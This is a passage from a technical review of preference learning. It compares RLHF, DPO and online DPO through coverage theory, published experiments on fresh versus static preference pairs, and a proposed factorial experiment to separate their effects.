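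In the toy case where the reward model scores "Vienna" at 3, RLHF may sample "Vienna" thousands of times and get the same score each time. More sampling only brings the policy closer to its optimum, which answers "Vienna" 49% of the time.

Labeling the same samples would quickly expose the error. About half of the pairs drawn from that policy compare "Vienna" with another answer, so twenty new pairs would include about ten such comparisons. Getting ten from π_ref would take about 500 pairs.

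New labels are much less likely to correct a score that is too low. If the reward model scored "Vienna" at −3, the policy would give that answer about six times in a million, and annotators would almost never see it. This is harmless when the answer is wrong, but a rare correct answer would also go unseen. Finding such answers requires deliberate exploration, such as a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain.

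An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that sampling new responses in RLHF can't replace missing comparisons. They trained Llama-2-7B with PPO on SafeRLHF and measured helpfulness relative to a published model. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised helpfulness from 1.69 to 5.88. Also removing the pairs in which both were safe lowered it to −8.04, and the model often refused to answer. Every remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe response, so the reward model had learned about safety but not about which safe answers are helpful. PPO continued to sample new responses, but this same reward model scored them, so they couldn't supply the missing information.

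Sampling new responses can improve a policy even without new preference labels. It applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy currently produces and, as Swamy and colleagues argue, may help the policy learn to generate responses that the reward model already scores highly.

### How new labels improve coverage

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple form of online DPO. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and training minimises the DPO loss on the new batch. The reference policy in the loss is always the original π_ref.

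The analysis uses loglinear policies and assumes that the policy class contains π*. A policy's coverage constant measures how much more the features can vary under π* than under that policy when it supplies the data. Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and those of π*, and let C(r) be the largest coverage constant of any policy within that distance of π*. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

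If each batch contains n comparisons, then, leaving out logarithms, the distance after the next round satisfies

r_next² ≤ A · C(r)/n,

where A depends on the number of features, the size of the weights and β. A policy closer to π* produces responses that reveal more about π*, so the next batch gives a more accurate estimate. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle.

For example, suppose A = 1, C(r) = e^(2r), the starting distance is 3 and each batch has 400 comparisons:

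| Round | Coverage constant when sampling | Distance bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.057 |

The three rounds use 1,200 comparisons. If all of them came from π_ref, the coverage constant would stay at 403 and the bound would be 0.58. Lowering the bound to 0.057 with samples from π_ref alone would take about 123,000 comparisons.

The first batch has to be large enough to start this process. With 40 comparisons per batch, the bound after the first round is 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so the second batch isn't guaranteed to have better coverage. In general, the theorem requires each batch to be at least proportional to C(R), where R is the limit on the starting distance. With new labels, a poor starting policy therefore still increases the number of comparisons needed, but only for a few batches instead of for every later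 improvement in accuracy.

With β set to about 1/R, reaching a distance of ε takes the following numbers of comparisons, ignoring constants and some logarithms:

- at least C(R)/ε² for any offline method in the worst case,
- the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) log(R/ε) for online DPO.

With R = 5, C(R) = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, these are 1 million and about 39,000. At ε = 0.01, they are 100 million and 250,000. Kim and colleagues call the separation exponential because the factor multiplying C(R) falls from 1/ε² to a logarithm. Online DPO still needs R²/ε² comparisons, so the total number of labels falls by less, in this example by at most a factor of 400.

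The offline lower bound applies to every estimator that learns from pairs sampled from π_ref. This includes RLHF with a fixed reward model, even though RLHF samples new responses while training its policy.

The theorem can't be used to choose a batch size because its constants are far too large. With 1,000 features and the most favourable feature covariance, the published condition requires about 3 billion comparisons before multiplying by C(R). The theorem explains how online DPO can improve its own data, but practitioners have to find a workable batch size by experiment.

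Kim and colleagues also study how to divide the labels among batches. If coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, the best schedule has a large first batch, smaller batches as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision. Alternatively, half of each batch can come from a fixed set of pairs chosen to cover every direction in feature space. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons needed no longer depends on C(R). Like the pessimistic algorithms in the previous section, this method needs known features. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* addresses the similar problem of choosing which pairs to label for DPO under a fixed budget.

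### What a fixed reward model can't fix

Kim and colleagues also analyse training on new samples scored by a fixed reward model, using the distillation loss from earlier. These scores have no random labelling noise, so the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. But it never falls below the reward model's own error under π*, because the policy learns to produce the responses that the reward model scores highly.

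The choice of reference policy also matters in repeated training. REBEL, an existing distillation method, uses the previous round's policy as its new reference. If each round is solved exactly, the policy after K rounds is proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(K r̂(y)/β).

This is the same as dividing β by K. With β = 0.5 and the reward model that scores "Vienna" at 3, a second round would raise the probability of "Vienna" from 49% to 98%. Keeping the original π_ref in the loss or subtracting the implicit reward already learned avoids this.

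Their experiments support the advantage of fresh pairs, though not the predicted rates. In the first experiment, they trained a Pythia model with about 1 billion parameters to write TL;DR summaries, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled the pairs. Online DPO sampled and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, whereas offline DPO made five passes over the first round's pairs. Online DPO kept improving, while offline DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

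However, online DPO had five times as many labels, so some of the benefit could come from the extra labels rather than from the policy that supplied the responses. A fairer test would give offline DPO five batches sampled from π_ref.

In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and again used an existing reward model as the labeller. The table shows win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled to adjust for judges' preference for long answers.

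| Training | Offline, final pass | Online, final round |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The win rate before training was 32.0%. DPO and preference distillation had three passes or rounds, and REBEL had five. Online REBEL peaked at 43.8% in the third round and then declined, as predicted, but only slightly. The version that subtracts the learned reward reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

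### When old pairs work better than new ones

Fresh samples can also be worse training data than responses from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICLR 2026, compared DPO on the static UltraFeedback pairs with DPO on pairs sampled from the model being trained. PairRM, a model that compares two responses, labelled both sets. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates.

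| Model | Before DPO | Static pairs | Own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

For Llama-3, the gain from training on its own samples was about three times the gain from static pairs. For Zephyr, it was about 0.4 times the gain from static pairs, and Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own samples.

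A second round of training changed the ranking for Zephyr. After a first round on static pairs, it gained another 12.5 points from a round on its own samples, reaching 33.3%, but only 3.0 points from a round on more static pairs, reaching 23.8%. Two rounds on its own samples brought it to only 19.2%.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model produces few good responses and needs diverse examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already produces reasonable responses and benefits more from high-quality ones.

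To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of using the model's own responses, they trained Zephyr on responses sampled from Llama-3, which were less diverse than the static responses but of higher quality. Training on these responses added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 for static pairs, and 8.6 in the second, compared with 3.0. Since none of the Llama-3 responses came from Zephyr, this supports the idea that a model benefits from different data at different stages of training. But Zephyr's own samples added even more in the second round, although its win rate at that point was below Llama-3's, so closeness to the current policy probably helps in addition to quality.

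The result fits the theory of Kim and colleagues, in which the first batch must be large if the starting policy covers good responses poorly. A weak model's own pairs mostly compare one poor response with another, whereas UltraFeedback's static pairs contain responses that Zephyr would rarely produce. The lower bound for offline learning doesn't apply to the UltraFeedback pairs in the same form, because they didn't come from π_ref.

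Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing the data. For each prompt, a preference model compares the policy's two responses with the two static ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the test recommends new samples. Before training, they won 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The published formula for this score has the two counts reversed.)

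The test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases, which covered five models with three starting points each. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples, when the score was 58% but static pairs still worked better. The test measures only which responses are better, not which are more diverse, so its success doesn't confirm the diversity part of the explanation. Some of the differences it predicted were very small.

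The benefit of fresh samples can also depend on the loss. When Sun and colleagues used SLiC instead of DPO, training Llama-3 on static pairs and then on its own samples lowered its win rate to 12.7%, about half of what it was before training.

### The first direct comparisons

In early comparisons, RLHF and DPO often differed in several ways at once. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B models on about 170,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then scored their responses with a separate reward model. PPO scored 0.718, DPO 0.611 and the supervised model 0.532. Human raters preferred PPO's responses to DPO's 45% of the time, preferred DPO's 29% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

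An iterative version of DPO, trained on its own samples with labels from a learned reward model, scored 0.678. Fresh samples scored by a reward model therefore appear to account for much of the gap, but the paper doesn't give the reward model's size. The PPO runs also used several improvements, including large batches and a reference policy that was slowly updated toward the trained one.

Xu and colleagues are among the few who changed the data for both methods. When they used only the basic helpfulness subset, PPO's gain over the supervised model fell from 0.186 to 0.070, and DPO's fell from 0.083 to 0.012. PPO kept 38% of its gain and DPO only 14%, although PPO lost more in absolute terms. The subset was smaller and narrower in subject, so the test can't separate the effects of coverage and sample size.

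They also varied how close the starting model was to the preference data, which affected PPO much less than DPO in both tests. On SafeRLHF, training on safe responses first made DPO much safer but hardly changed PPO's rate of safe answers (99.5% without it and 99.6% with it). On APPS, a set of programming problems, similar preparation raised DPO's success rate from 0.24% to 12.8% and PPO's from 13.8% to 15.1%.

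However, PPO's reward on the programming tasks came from running its programs against test cases, so it had new and nearly perfect feedback on its own samples rather than scores from a model trained on old comparisons. On CodeContests, a harder set, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2% and offline DPO none. Iterative DPO also used test results but solved only 3.2%, so access to this feedback doesn't fully explain PPO's advantage. The result may be better evidence of how well PPO uses a reliable reward than of how preference learning works with few labels.

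*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled comparison. DPO, PPO and the reward model all started from the same 13-billion-parameter model, TÜLU 2. DPO and the reward model were trained on the same pairs, with at most 60,908 from each dataset, and PPO used the same prompts. The table gives average scores over six groups of benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

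| Dataset | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, since DPO's scores differed by up to 6.3 points between datasets. Chatbot Arena had only 20,465 pairs, but PPO's lead there was the same as on UltraFeedback. This comparison provides little evidence about the effect of sample size, because the datasets also differed in their sources and subjects.

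Ivison and colleagues then tested how much a better reward model would help PPO. With UltraFeedback, increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the PPO policy's average score from 62.2 to 62.8 and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on a larger mixture of datasets improved its score on a reward-model benchmark from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO policy's average fell to 61.6. In this comparison, a larger or better-trained reward model changed the average by no more than the difference between PPO and DPO, although it is a confound in many comparisons.

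### Separating the sampling from the loss

PPO and DPO differ in both loss and data. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed the difference in loss by using the IPO loss for both an online and an offline arm. The offline arm trained on recorded pairs, while the online arm trained on pairs from the current policy, labelled by a preference model that had learned from the same recorded pairs.

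They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model and judged them with a separate "gold" preference model. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and online training reached a higher peak. Its lead was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. They pooled offline results from many settings but used one fixed group of settings online, so better tuning doesn't explain the online lead.

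Tang and colleagues tested several explanations and concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at classifying which of two responses was preferred, but worse at generating responses. The gap remained with larger policies and with a different type of loss.

The finding on coverage does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the hypothesis tested was about diversity, meaning that an online run samples from many successive policies. In the theory, coverage means how well the data represent the responses of a particular policy. Generating the offline pairs from a distribution close to the starting policy did improve offline training. This can improve coverage of nearby policies even if it reduces diversity.

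Tajwar and colleagues (2024) studied similar questions in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. According to Sun and colleagues, they used experiments and theory, and found that methods with on-policy sampling are generally preferable in practice. The results for Zephyr and Phi-2 are exceptions.

The 2025 TL;DR experiments by Swamy and colleagues are the cleanest comparison described so far, because both arms used the same loss and the same human comparisons. Online DPO's lead could therefore come from better regularization, an explicit reward that generalizes better, or easier learning from samples, but not from new human labels.

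The next table shows what the main comparisons controlled.

| Comparison | Same preference pairs? | Extra data or size for the reward model | Coverage or dataset size varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Apparently | Size not given | Both together, using a subset |
| Xu and colleagues, code | No | Real test results | Only the starting model |
| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | None in the main test | Five datasets, with no separate control of either |
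| Tang and colleagues | Yes | No extra preference data | Coverage, in separate tests |
| Swamy and colleagues | Yes | None | A second, narrower dataset |
| Kim and colleagues, summaries | Only in the first round | Labeller larger than the policy | Sampling and number of labels together |
| Sun and colleagues | No, same prompts only | No RLHF arm | Source of the responses |

*DDO-RM* (2026) introduces another method that uses a reward model. It treats its comparison with DPO as a reference point and says that the fair test is against PPO with the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. That test would show which method uses a reward model better. A comparison with DPO is still needed to learn whether having a reward model helps at all, provided that the reward model was trained only on DPO's pairs.

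### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment varies every factor in combination with every other, so it can measure each effect separately. Here the factors would be coverage, the number of comparisons, the type of reward and the use of new samples. The last two define eight training methods:

| Use of new samples | Implicit reward | Explicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | DPO | Distillation on recorded pairs |
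| KL penalty only | HyPO | Distillation with the same penalty |
| Scores from a fixed reward | Training on scores from a frozen DPO model | RLHF |
| New preference labels | Online DPO | RLHF with a regularly refitted reward model |

Testing each method with good and poor coverage, and with few and many comparisons, would take 32 experimental conditions. To vary coverage alone, we could build two datasets of equal size about unsafe requests. In one, half of the pairs would compare a refusal with a compliant answer. In the other, every pair would contain either two refusals or two compliant answers. To vary sample size, we could draw 2,000 or 50,000 pairs from each distribution.

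All methods should start from the same model and use the same prompts. The four explicit-reward methods should use reward models of the same size as the policy. Methods that receive new labels should begin with fewer recorded pairs, so that every method uses the same total number of labels. A large gold reward model could supply all the labels cheaply, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and human raters could check the final policies. Since the methods move different distances from π_ref, the results should cover a range of KL values.

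The explanations in earlier sections predict different results. If explicit rewards generalise better, distillation should beat DPO without any new samples, especially with 2,000 pairs. If the missing KL penalty is the main problem, HyPO should close most of the gap when coverage is poor. If learning to generate is the hard part, scored samples should help with either type of reward, even when coverage is good. If the old pairs contain no evidence about an important preference, only new labels should reliably correct it.

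Existing studies cover some of these cells. Ivison et al., Tang et al. and Swamy et al. compare offline training on an implicit reward with online training on an explicit one, but they change the reward type and the use of samples together. Fisch et al. compare DPO with distillation on the same 30,000 pairs and vary how often the longer response wins. Song et al. test HyPO at one dataset size. Kim et al. and Sun et al. test online DPO with new labels, but those labels come from models, and neither study holds the total number of labels fixed.

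There is less evidence on small datasets. Shi and colleagues varied the number of pairs in their GPT-2 experiment, but didn't compare the policies each reward would produce. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets using 65, 97 or 325 pairs. DPO improved a measure of text overlap by 0.28, 0.19 and 0 points, respectively. The 325 pairs used only 65 prompts, which suggests that more pairs per prompt can't replace more prompts. The study didn't test RLHF, and the gains are too small to rank the datasets with confidence.

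*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* varies coverage by changing the mix of pairs in its three-response example, but its policies have only one parameter. The subset experiment of Xu and colleagues is the closest match for full language models. None of these studies trains a policy on scores from a frozen DPO model, or varies coverage and sample size separately for both RLHF and DPO. A smaller experiment with only DPO, distillation and RLHF would need twelve cells and no new labels. It could show whether RLHF's advantage on small or poorly covered datasets comes from its reward model or from the samples it trains on.
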